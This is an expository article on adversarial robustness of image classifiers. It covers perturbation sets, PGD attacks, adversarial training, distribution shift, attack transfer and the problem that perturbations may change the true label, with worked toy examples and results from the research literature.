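# Does adversarial robustness predict robustness to distribution shift and the transfer of attacks between models?

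## Adversarial robustness, distribution shift and attack transfer

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving correct answers when an attacker makes small, deliberate changes to its inputs. The standard example is an image classifier, which may mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly after an attacker adds a carefully computed pattern too faint for a person to notice. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces such attacks back to 1988. Modern work on them began in 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to compute these patterns for neural networks.

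Researchers study models' vulnerability to adversarial attack partly for security and partly because it might reveal something more general. A model that resists attack might also cope better with data unlike its training data (distribution shift) and be harder to mislead with attacks built on a different model (attack transfer). Whether robustness predicts either of these depends a good deal on the definitions, and researchers often use one word for several things.

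### Classifiers and perturbations

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "panda". The correct label for each input is given by a true labelling function, or oracle, which in practice is approximated by human judgement. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y) on labelled examples (x, y) from a training distribution D. The loss is large when the model gives the correct label little probability. In the photograph example, D is the process that produced the photographs, including its mix of cameras, animals and backgrounds. Test accuracy is the share of new examples from D that the model labels correctly. Because this is an average, a model with high test accuracy can still mislabel inputs that D would almost never produce.

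An attacker looks for exactly such inputs, so the first thing to settle is which inputs the attacker may use. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this choice the starting point: fix the allowed changes, then ask for a model that withstands all of them. The perturbation set S(x) contains the altered versions of x that the attacker may use. Usually it is a ball around x. Treat the image as a long list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and allow every image within some distance ε of the original. Two distances dominate the field:

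- In the ℓ∞ ball, no single value may change by more than ε, but all of them may change at once.
- In the ℓ2 ball, the ordinary straight-line distance (the square root of the summed squared changes) may not exceed ε. The attacker can spend this budget on a few pixels or spread it thinly over all of them.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses a radius of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images. Digital images commonly store each value in 256 levels, so 8/255 means eight levels up or down. Shifting all 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, well outside the ℓ2 ball. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 ball but is far outside the ℓ∞ ball. Because neither ball contains the other, a claim that a model is robust is only definite if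 it specifies the set of allowed changes.

With the set fixed, robust error is the share of inputs for which the model misclassifies at least one member of the set:

$$R_S(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,\text{some } x' \in S(x) \text{ has } f(x') \neq y\,\big]$$

Adversarial robustness is one minus this number. It cannot exceed test accuracy, because the ball around x includes the unaltered x. The formula also keeps y fixed for every point in S(x), so it assumes that every perturbation in the set is admissible, meaning that it leaves the true label unchanged. Checking this assumption requires the true labelling function.

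### Attacks, training and proof

No one can try every image in a ball of 3,072 dimensions, so attackers search. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues start at a random point inside the ball. It then repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the direction in which a slight change raises the loss.
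2. Move every pixel value a small step α in that direction.
3. If the result has left S(x), project it back to the nearest point inside. For the ℓ∞ ball this just means clipping each value to within ε of the original.

In symbols, with Π for the projection:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent, as used in these attacks, increases the loss, which is equivalent to descending the negative of the loss. The older fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), takes a single step of size ε.

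Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small; adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the model against it. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current model, then updates the parameters on the perturbed images with their original labels. The objective covers only the chosen perturbation set, so a perfect solution would guarantee resistance to perturbations in that set but not to other changes.

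Empirical robustness is the share of test images on which an attack fails to find an error. If an attack finds errors on 450 of 1,000 images, adversarial robustness on those images is at most 55%, since a stronger attack might find more. Certified robustness is the share of images for which a method proves that the model returns the correct label everywhere in S(x). If the proof succeeds for 300 of the same 1,000 images, adversarial robustness is at least 30%, so the true figure lies between 30% and 55%.

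That gap is hard to close. Croce and colleagues note that exact computation is NP-hard for these balls even with single-layer networks, and that a badly tuned attack makes a model look more robust than it is. They therefore run four different attacks in sequence and report the upper bound. NIST describes two main ways to prove robustness. Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier that returns the original classifier's most likely answer under random Gaussian noise, which gives a provable ℓ2 guarantee. Formal verification applies logical solvers and similar tools to the network itself, but the computation required limits the size of network it can handle. A provable guarantee is stronger evidence than a failed attack, but it covers only the stated set.

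### Four quantities that share a name

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, reprints the field's standard example, from Goodfellow and colleagues, in which an unnoticeable perturbation changes a model's answer from "panda" to "gibbon". The same example can illustrate all four of the quantities that papers on "robustness" measure.

| Quantity | Data | Attacker | Example |
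|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness on ordinary data | Training distribution | Searches S(x) against the model under test | The panda photograph plus a faint pattern computed for this model |
| Shifted accuracy | Shifted distribution | None | A pencil sketch of a panda |
| Adversarial robustness on shifted data | Shifted distribution | Searches S(x) around each shifted input | A panda in fog, plus a faint pattern computed for the foggy image |
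| Attack transfer | Usually the training distribution | Searches against one model, then tries the result on another | The panda photograph with a pattern computed for model A, given to model B |

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built *OODRobustBench* to measure adversarial robustness on shifted data, because most evaluations of adversarial robustness use only data from the training distribution. The benchmark also covers what they call threat shift, where the images come from the training distribution but the attack differs from the one the model trained against, for instance by allowing larger perturbations (a larger ε) or by changing colours. "Robustness under distribution shift" may therefore mean accuracy on unaltered sketches, accuracy on sketches under attack, or accuracy on photographs under an unfamiliar attack, and a model's scores on the three may differ.

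Unlike the other properties discussed here, attack transfer is a property of two models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes the usual setup, in which the attacker has full access to a source model (many papers call it the surrogate) and uses it to build adversarial examples. The attacker can't see the target model's parameters and doesn't query it while building the attack. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) defines as the target's misclassification rate on those examples. Taken literally, this definition also counts images that the target would have misclassified without an attack, so an inaccurate target can make an attack seem more effective than it is. Success also depends on whether the attack is untargeted, where any wrong label counts, or targeted, where only one chosen label does. Transfer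 has been known since the start of the modern field, when *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) described it as "cross model generalization".

"Transfer" has an unrelated and more common meaning in machine learning. In transfer learning, a developer adapts a model trained on one task to another, for example by training a general photo classifier further on pictures of aircraft. "Source" and "target" then refer to tasks. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) uses the word in this sense and is not about attacks transferring between models. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) is about whether adversarial robustness itself carries over when a robust model is adapted to a new task.

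### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) sort shifts by where the test images come from. A natural shift uses unmodified images. Their examples include ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. ImageNetV2 is a second test set meant to reproduce the original one for ImageNet, a large photograph collection widely used for testing in the field. ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes. A synthetic shift alters existing images, with simulated fog, noise, blur or a different artistic style.

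Taori and colleagues classify adversarial examples as synthetic shift, which is reasonable under their definition. But simulated fog is the same for every model tested, while an attacker computes a new perturbation for each model. Some tests are hard to place on either side of this distinction. ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photographs, but only ones that one particular network misclassified. In the video tests, a model's score on a frame depends on the worst of the frames around it, so ordinary footage serves as the perturbation set.

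Shifts can also be divided by what changes between training and testing. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) does this for features that do not determine the label, such as the colour of an aeroplane. In a diversity shift, some of these features occur in only one of the two settings, as when a model trained on photographs is tested on cartoons. In a correlation shift, the same features occur in both settings but their relation to the label changes. Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, was designed to produce a correlation shift. Colour is closely associated with the label in training, and the association flips in testing.

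Ye and colleagues give each kind a measure between 0 and 1. Write p for the training distribution and q for the test distribution, let z range over the features that do not determine the label, and split these into a set 𝒮 that occurs in only one of the two settings and a set 𝒯 that occurs in both. Then:

$$D_{\mathrm{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz \qquad D_{\mathrm{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

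Two toy examples show how D_div and D_cor behave, with sums in place of the integrals. If every training image is a photograph and every test image a sketch, D_div is ½(1 + 1) = 1 and D_cor is 0. In the second example, half the images are red and half green in both training and testing, but each colour goes with its own label 90% of the time in training and only 10% of the time in testing. Both colours appear in both settings, so D_div is 0. For each colour, the absolute differences in label probabilities add up to 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. The square root weights this by ½, which gives 0.8 per colour, so D_cor is ½(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. In both examples, the true labelling function is the same in training and testing.

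### Why anyone expected a link

All these failures seem to come from one problem, which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call shortcut learning. The model has learned a rule that works on ordinary test data but relies on the wrong features. In their best-known example, most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, so grass predicts the label "cow" very well. Grass is a spurious feature because it only correlates with the label, while the animal's shape is a core feature because it determines the label. A model that detects grass scores well on such photographs but fails when the cow is on a beach.

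Geirhos and colleagues think that adversarial examples are at least partly the same problem as failures under distribution shift, because the tiny changes act on patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see (non-robust features). On this view, an attack is the worst shift for a particular model. Attack transfer fits this view too, because two models that learned from similar data may have picked up the same spurious patterns. Adversarial training should then help with attacks, their transfer and distribution shift, because it penalises reliance on any feature that a small perturbation can overturn, and the remaining features should be closer to the core ones.

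That last step is doubtful. Changing each pixel value by up to 8/255 can reverse a faint texture, but it will not turn a meadow into a beach. A model could therefore resist every perturbation within that limit and still classify images by whether they contain grass.

Researchers questioned the focus on small perturbations early on, at first for security reasons. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that real attackers are rarely limited to such perturbations. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can evade an automated filter by cropping the picture, because the viewers do not mind. In 2019 some researchers raised a similar objection about distribution shift. They agreed that both problems arise because models depend on superficial correlations, and that adversarial examples are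 what a search for the worst shift finds. But they doubted that resistance to tiny perturbations makes a model robust. They argued that adversarial training may only replace one set of superficial patterns with another, and can make a model perform worse under changes that occur in practice. They wanted the field to define robustness more broadly and to test models against many kinds of change, with small perturbations as only one of them.

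## Why admissible perturbations depend on the true label

The assumption that every perturbation in the set is admissible is reasonable for a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda. It fails for a change that actually turns the panda into a gibbon, because the model should then answer "gibbon", but the formula for robust error counts that answer as a mistake. Whether a perturbation set is a fair test therefore depends on where the true label changes, and some definitions of an adversarial example ignore this.

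### Three definitions

Write c(x) for the true label of x, and suppose an attacker replaces x with some x′ from S(x). Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature by what they compare the model's answer f(x′) with:

- Prediction change: the attack succeeds if f(x′) ≠ f(x), so the model's answer is different from before.
- Original label: the attack succeeds if f(x′) ≠ c(x), so the answer differs from the true label of the unaltered input. Diochnos and colleagues call this "corrupted instance".
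- Own label: the attack succeeds if f(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the answer differs from the true label of the perturbed input itself. They call this "error region".

The usual formula for robust error follows the original-label definition, since y is just c(x).

A toy example shows that the three give different results. Suppose a parcel is truly heavy if it weighs at least 5 kg, but a classifier has learned a threshold of 5.4 kg. An attacker may add or remove up to 1 kg.

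| Weight before → after | True label | Prediction | Prediction change | Original label | Own label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 → 5.2 kg | light → heavy | light → light | no | no | success |
| 4.8 → 5.6 kg | light → heavy | light → heavy | success | success | no |
| 5.2 → 5.6 kg | heavy → heavy | light → heavy | success | no | no |
| 5.2 → 5.3 kg | heavy → heavy | light → light | no | success | success |
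| 5.6 → 5.2 kg | heavy → heavy | heavy → light | success | success | success |

When the parcel's weight changes from 4.8 to 5.6 kg, the classifier is right both times, but the change counts as a successful attack under two of the definitions. When the weight changes from 4.8 to 5.2 kg, the classifier ends up wrong, but this counts as an error only under the own-label definition.

According to Diochnos and colleagues, all three definitions agree if the model classifies the original input correctly and the perturbation does not change the true label. Both conditions are plausible for imperceptible changes to a photograph that the model classifies correctly, but neither holds in general.

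Some researchers build the conditions into the definition instead. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Gao and Qi, 2016) requires that the true label stay the same. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) also requires the model to be right about the original and wrong about the perturbed version. Only the last row of the table satisfies this definition. But the simpler definitions are still in use. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) calls prediction change a common definition, but notes that it ignores the true label. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses the original label.

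### Theorems that change with the definition

This would be a quibble if the definitions gave similar results, but they can give very different ones even for simple functions. Diochnos and colleagues studied inputs made of n random bits, where the attacker flips bits and the true label is 1 only if certain bits are all 1. (Such a function is a monotone conjunction; "bits 1, 5 and 8 are all 1" is an example.) They measured robustness as the average number of flips an attacker needs. With |f| and |c| for the number of bits that the model and the true function check, they proved:

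| Definition | Average number of flips needed |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | exactly \|f\|/2 + 2^(−\|f\|) |
| Original label | between \|f\|/4 and \|f\| + 1/2 |
| Own label | between min(\|f\|, \|c\|)/16 and 1 + min(\|f\|, \|c\|), or infinite if f = c |

They also ran a standard learning algorithm on inputs of 100 bits. The algorithm starts with a model that outputs 1 only when every bit is on, and it drops a bit from this requirement whenever that bit is off in a training example with label 1. If the true function requires only 20 bits to be on, about one random input in a million has label 1, so the algorithm almost never sees one and the model still requires all 100. To make this model output 1, an attacker has to switch on every bit that is off, which takes about 50 flips. To make it wrong, the attacker only has to switch on those of the 20 relevant bits that are off, which takes about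 10 flips, because the true label then becomes 1 while the model still outputs 0. The same model therefore has a robustness of about 50 under two of the definitions and about 10 under the third.

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* that the true labelling function can itself count as non-robust under the original-label definition. The label of a parity function, for example, depends on whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd, so flipping any one of those bits changes the true label. The function therefore has a robust error of 100% against an attacker who flips a single bit, even though it never gives a wrong answer. Its robust error under the own-label definition is zero.

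Gourdeau's later thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), shows that a classifier that ignores its input can have lower original-label robust error than the true function. Suppose the true label is 1 only if three particular bits are all 1, and the attacker may flip one bit. Of the eight equally likely settings of those bits, one flip can change the true label in four: the setting with no zeros and the three with exactly one zero. The true function's original-label robust error is therefore 50%. A classifier that always answers 0 is wrong only when all three bits are originally 1, and attacks can't change its answer, so its robust error is 12.5%.

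Theorems about whether accuracy and robustness conflict also depend on which perturbations count as adversarial. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018), a perturbation is adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as a person, gives the same label before and after it. If the reference classifier is as accurate as possible, then any function that minimises ordinary error plus a weighted adversarial error is also as accurate as possible, so there is no trade-off. Without the same-label requirement, the result needs an extra assumption, that the true label almost never changes within distance ε of an input. The theorem covers all possible functions, so it doesn't rule out a trade-off for a real network trained on limited data.

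Despite these problems, researchers still use the original-label definition because it is easy to apply. As Gourdeau and colleagues point out, checking it at x requires only the model and the correct label of x, which any labelled dataset provides. The own-label definition requires the true label at every perturbed point, and the training data don't contain those labels.

Suppose that two bits always agree in the data and the true label equals one of them. No amount of this data is enough to tell which one. A model that reads either bit has perfect test accuracy, but the two models disagree once an attacker flips one of the bits. If the true bit is chosen at random, any learner's expected own-label robust error is at least 50%. Gourdeau and colleagues generalised this argument. They showed that, without assumptions about the distribution, no non-trivial class of functions can be learned robustly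 from a polynomial number of examples if an attacker can flip even one bit. Assumptions about the distribution can make robust learning possible. For example, when inputs are uniformly random, monotone conjunctions are robustly learnable if the attacker flips on the order of log n of the n input bits, but not if the number of flips grows faster than that.

### The circularity

These results point to a problem with the whole project of specifying what a model should resist. It can be laid out as an argument with three premises:

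1. A valid perturbation set contains only changes that preserve the true label.
2. Checking that a change preserves the true label requires the true labelling function.
3. Anyone who had the true labelling function would not need the classifier.

If all three hold, nobody who needs a robust classifier can check that it is being made robust to the right perturbations. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a similar paradox for defenders, in which a definition precise enough to identify adversarial examples would already be a perfect defence.

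The parity and conjunction examples support premise 1, since a perturbation set that includes label changes penalises correct answers. The size of this problem varies. Under the original-label definition, the true function's robust error equals the share of inputs that have a label change somewhere in their perturbation set. If that share is 1%, the measurement is only slightly off. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, proved a version of this, showing that when the share is small, the most robust classifier is less accurate than the most accurate one by at most that share. They also constructed a case in which a slightly larger radius makes the two classifiers disagree on half of all inputs, so misjudging the radius slightly can have a large effect.

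Premise 2 requires the true function to cover inputs outside the data distribution. Petersen and Zech illustrate this with a picture of a panda covered in computed noise. The process that produced the training photographs would not produce this picture, but people still see a panda in it. We could not use a function that was correct only on natural photographs to determine the picture's label.

Still, premise 2 is too strong. Checking a perturbation requires judging whether two inputs have the same label, which is sometimes possible without knowing the label. Someone who can't tell a panda from a gibbon can be confident that brightening one pixel by one level out of 256 did not turn one into the other. The judgement gets harder as the perturbation grows, and for large perturbations it may require all the knowledge needed for classification.

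Premise 3 is the weakest. Many security tasks do have an oracle, as Wang and colleagues pointed out in reply to the objection that machine learning would be pointless if the oracle were easy to model. For example, one can check whether a PDF file is malicious by opening it in a virtual machine and watching what happens. People still use classifiers for this because they are faster. Human labellers are also a slow oracle, able to check a few thousand perturbed images but not every image in a 3,072-dimensional ball. The circularity therefore rules out an exact and complete check but still allows partial ones.

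### A distance that matches the true label

The most precise version of the circularity comes from Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Most perturbation sets are balls, so they asked what distance would make a ball contain the right things. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs with the same true label than to any input with a different one:

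$$c(x)=c(x_1)\ \text{ and }\ c(x)\neq c(x_2)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathrm{dist}(x,x_1)<\mathrm{dist}(x,x_2)$$

Pixel distances such as ℓ2 and ℓ∞ don't reliably track whether a change to an image alters its true label. Shifting a photograph of a panda sideways by a few pixels leaves its label the same, but can produce a larger distance than painting a small object out of a picture, which changes the label if that object is what was labelled.

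Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that gives x a different true label. Without alignment, some inputs with the same label as x can be further away than ε*(x). A radius below ε*(x) leaves those inputs outside the ball, so a model can pass the test and still get them wrong. A radius above ε*(x) includes an input with a different true label, which a model gets wrong if it gives the same answer throughout the ball. Tramèr and colleagues use the term "invariance adversarial example" for an input whose true label has changed while the model's prediction has not, such as the parcel that went from 4.8 to 5.2 kg.

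Their Lemma 4 states that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with the oracle. The proof shows how to construct each from the other.

- From distance to classifier: keep one labelled example of each class. Given a new input x, find which example is closest and return its label. By alignment, the example that shares x's label is closer than all the others, so the answer is always right. For handwritten digits, ten labelled images would be enough to classify every digit perfectly.
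- From classifier to distance: given a perfect classifier f, set dist(x, x′) = 0 if f(x) = f(x′) and 1 otherwise. Inputs with the same label are at distance 0 and inputs with different labels are at distance 1, so the distance is aligned.

The proof is correct, and it is short because alignment is such a strong condition. It requires every photograph of a panda, from any angle and in any light, to be closer to this one than any photograph of something else is. Testing a model's robustness requires only a ball in which the true label doesn't change. For that it is enough to know some positive radius safely below ε*(x), and a cautious guess may do. The lemma therefore rules out a perfect distance but not a conservative set that is safe for most inputs.

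A conservative set gives up coverage. Suppose inputs are points on a line, and the true label is red to the right of 0 and blue to the left. Input A is at 0.2, so it is red and 0.2 from the true boundary. Input B is at −2.0, so it is blue and 2.0 from the boundary. Both are tested with a radius of 1, on a model that predicts red to the right of −0.9 and blue to the left. The model predicts red throughout the ball around A, which runs from −0.8 to 1.2, and blue throughout the ball around B, which runs from −3 to −1, so its robust error is zero.

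Yet the model is wrong everywhere between −0.9 and 0. Moving A by 0.7, to −0.5, changes its true label to blue while the model still predicts red, so a radius of 1 was too large for A. Moving B by 1.2, to −0.8, leaves its true label blue, but the model now predicts red, so a radius of 1 was too small for B. At that radius, even the true labelling function fails the test at A and gets a robust error of 50%. A radius just under 0.2 would leave both true labels unchanged, but it would cover only a tenth of the distance over which B's label holds. To avoid this problem, Chowdhury and Urner propose a radius that varies with the input, but their ideal version depends on the optimal classifier.

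Varying the radius would not be enough, because whether a perturbation changes the label also depends on its direction. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) altered a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with an ℓ∞ size of 240/255. Noise, motion blur and a change of saturation left it recognisable as a rose hip, but the fourth alteration turned it into something else. Any ℓ∞ ball around the original photograph that is large enough to include the blurred picture therefore also includes the one with a different label.

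### Label changes inside the ball

To find out whether real models have this problem, Tramèr and colleagues tried to change the true labels of images from MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale handwritten digits. For each of 100 random test images, a program took training images of other digits, rotated, shifted and resized them slightly to find a close match, and then moved the original towards that match as far as the radius allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people labelled the results, mixed in with unaltered digits. An attempt succeeded if at least 70% of them chose the same new label.

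| ℓ∞ radius | Labels changed by the program | Labels changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

None of the unaltered images got a new label. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, a radius of 0.4 lets the attacker lighten the black background to mid-grey and dim white ink to 0.6, which is evidently enough for a patient person to turn most digits into different ones. The program succeeded less often mainly because it missed label-changing perturbations within this radius.

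They then tested a model from other researchers, which had a certified (provable) robustness of 87% at radius 0.4. The model agreed with the human labellers on about 60% of the program's images (the paper gives both 60% and 63%). It agreed with them on 12% of the hand-made images, close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten digits.

These two figures mostly reflect how often people changed their labels. A model that always kept the original label would agree with people on roughly 63% of the program's images and 12% of the hand-made ones. This model kept the original label on 96% of the program's images, as the certificate guaranteed. The proof is valid, but the label it guarantees is wrong wherever the true label has changed.

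Tramèr and colleagues also compared models on only the images for which people had changed their label, counting how often each model gave the new label. At radius 0.3, an undefended network gave it for 33% of these images, and a network adversarially trained at that radius gave it for none. The number of images is small, because people changed their label for only about a fifth of the program's attempts at this radius, but every robust model tested did worse than the undefended one at both radii. An earlier study, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), found a similar gap, with 38% agreement for a robust model and 54% for a baseline.

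They also found a problem with conservative sets. In a series of networks trained at radii from 0 to 0.4, agreement with people fell as the radius grew. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 were more vulnerable to label-changing perturbations than the undefended network. Resistance to ordinary attacks, however, did not extend beyond the training radius. A network trained at 0.3 kept 92% accuracy under attack at 0.3 but only 7% at 0.4. So even if the true label never changes within a small ball, training on that ball can still leave a model too unresponsive to changes outside it.

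Tramèr and colleagues explain that a model can ignore changes to the true label and still do well on the test set by relying on features that predict the label in the dataset and are harder to perturb than the label itself. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign that a digit is an 8, and perturbations of size 0.4 don't change it much, but it doesn't define an 8. In their mathematical example, the true label is determined by the sign of a feature equal to +1/2 or −1/2. A second, spurious feature, equal to +1 or −1, agrees with the label about 95% of the time. A model that uses only the spurious feature has a robust accuracy of about 95% at radius 0.99, because no perturbation of that size can flip the feature's sign. But a perturbation slightly larger than 1/2 can flip the true label, so an attacker can make the model wrong on every input. Adversarial training at radius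 0.99 would favour the spurious feature over the one that determines the label.

Training on label-changing images with correct labels might help, but someone has to supply the labels. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) had ten people label 500 such images and used the most common answer for each. Tramèr and colleagues tried a method that needs no new labels, rotating and shifting the training images to make the model rely less on accidental features. The resulting models agreed with people more often, although those trained at large radii still did worse than the undefended network.

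Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which anyone had trained models to resist large perturbations, and because pixel-by-pixel comparison is more meaningful for digits than for photographs. They acknowledge that MNIST can be a poor choice for studying adversarial examples, but expect the same trade-off to appear on other datasets once models can resist perturbations large enough to change the true label.

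This choice limits what the experiment shows about other data. Radii of 0.3 and 0.4 are about ten times the 8/255 that is standard for CIFAR-10, and the experiment provides no evidence that 8/255 is enough to change what a person sees. Digits are also unusually easy to turn into one another. A few strokes can turn several of them into an 8, whereas CIFAR-10 classes such as boats and dogs are generally well separated, as Gourdeau's thesis points out. For colour images, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably misled human labellers on CIFAR-10, and other work that used a robust model to blend one class into another at 32/255. They also replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, and found that random noise of the same ℓ2 size as that change was imperceptible.

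## Substitutes for the true labelling function

Researchers can't check the true label of every image in a perturbation set, so they use a substitute to decide which changes preserve the label. The substitute may be the distance between labelled examples, another neural network, or a group of people. Each relies on an assumption about where the true label changes, and that assumption is sometimes false.

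### The gap between classes

The usual argument for a small fixed radius is that images of different things lie far apart, so a small change can't move an image from one class to another. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) made this precise by calling a distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. They then measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between differently labelled training images in four datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which covers some of ImageNet's classes. They excluded a handful of duplicated or very noisy images from these two datasets.

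| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Smallest gap between classes | Half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

In all four datasets, half the gap between classes is larger than the usual perturbation radius. Yang and colleagues proved that under r-separation some classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust at radius r. Their classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. An input from class y starts at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other class. After a move of at most r, it is at most r from its own class and still at least r from the others, so the classifier still labels it y. They concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness seen in practice comes from current training methods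 and is not forced by the data.

But the theorem assumes that y is still the correct label after the move. Suppose the training data contain parcels of 2 kg, all light, and parcels of 8 kg, all heavy. The gap is 6 kg, so r is 3 kg, and the nearest-class classifier puts its threshold at 5 kg. Any true threshold between 2 and 8 kg fits the data equally well. If the true threshold is 3 kg, adding 1.5 kg to a 2 kg parcel makes it heavy, but the classifier still labels it light. Under the theorem, that label counts as robust even though it is wrong.

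Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying distribution may contain closer pairs too rare to appear in the samples they measured. More data would reveal such pairs, but it would not help if parcels between 2 and 8 kg never occur. MNIST may be similar, since Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large version of it, made of centred and straightened digits, might not contain their altered images. Yet the images that people relabelled at radius 0.3 were well within half the gap between classes. The distance from an image to the nearest example of another class is an upper limit on the smallest label-changing perturbation, so it can't establish a safe radius, which requires a lower limit.

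### A radius for each input

The radius that Chowdhury and Urner proposed instead varies with the input. Write f* for the most accurate classifier possible, and B_f(x) for the largest ball around x on which a classifier f gives a single answer. Their adaptive robust loss is:

$$\ell^{\mathrm{ar}}(f,x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f(x)\neq y \ \text{ or } \ B_{f^*}(x)\not\subseteq B_f(x)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

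So f must give a constant answer around x for at least as far as f* does. By construction, this requirement never penalizes f* itself. But nobody has f*, and it is determined only where data occur. Elsewhere, Chowdhury and Urner give it the label of the nearer class, so f* would also put the parcel threshold at 5 kg.

They therefore propose a version that needs only labelled data. They measure the distance ρ from each training example to the nearest example with a different label, then require the model to give the same label throughout a ball around the example whose radius is a chosen fraction of ρ. If the fraction is at most ½, balls with different labels never overlap.

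Their illustration has four points. Those at (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9) have label 0, and those at (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2) have label 1. A horizontal boundary at height 1 classifies all four correctly and passes a test with a fixed radius of 0.1, but it is only 0.1 from the point at (1, 0.9), whose nearest point with the other label is 1.1 away. If each point's radius is instead half the distance to the nearest point with the other label, the two points on the left get a radius of 0.1 and the two on the right get 0.55. The horizontal boundary then fails, and a model has to bend it upwards on the right to pass.

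Chowdhury and Urner analysed training on data enlarged in this way for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example. They proved that its ordinary error still approaches zero as the data grow, provided the true label is a fixed function of the input. They conjecture the same for other learning methods. Their bound on the number of examples needed includes a factor of (3√d/r)^d, where d is the number of input values and r depends on how much of the data lies near the boundary. Since r can't exceed √d, this factor is at least 3^3,072 for CIFAR-10 images, so the result supports the approach in principle but the bound is too large to guide practice.

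The proof concerns ordinary accuracy and doesn't show that the true label stays constant inside the balls. By Yang and colleagues' measurements on MNIST, a fraction of ½ would give every training image an ℓ∞ radius of at least 0.369, and changes that large can make people see a different digit. A smaller fraction would be safer, but choosing it requires some knowledge of where labels change.

### Safe and unsafe directions

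Muthukumar and colleagues, whose rose hip stayed recognisable under three large changes but not a fourth, designed a measure that depends on direction as well as size. They call a direction u unsafe at x if moving far enough along it changes the true label. Let g(x, u) be the distance at which that first happens. The threat of a perturbation δ, which they call its projected displacement, is:

$$d(x,\delta)=\sup_{u\ \text{unsafe at}\ x}\ \frac{\max(\langle \delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{g(x,u)}$$

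The numerator is how far δ goes in the direction u, and the denominator is how far a perturbation in that direction must go to change the label. If δ changes the true label, its own direction is unsafe and its length is at least g, so its threat is at least 1. Therefore, no perturbation with threat below 1 changes the true label.

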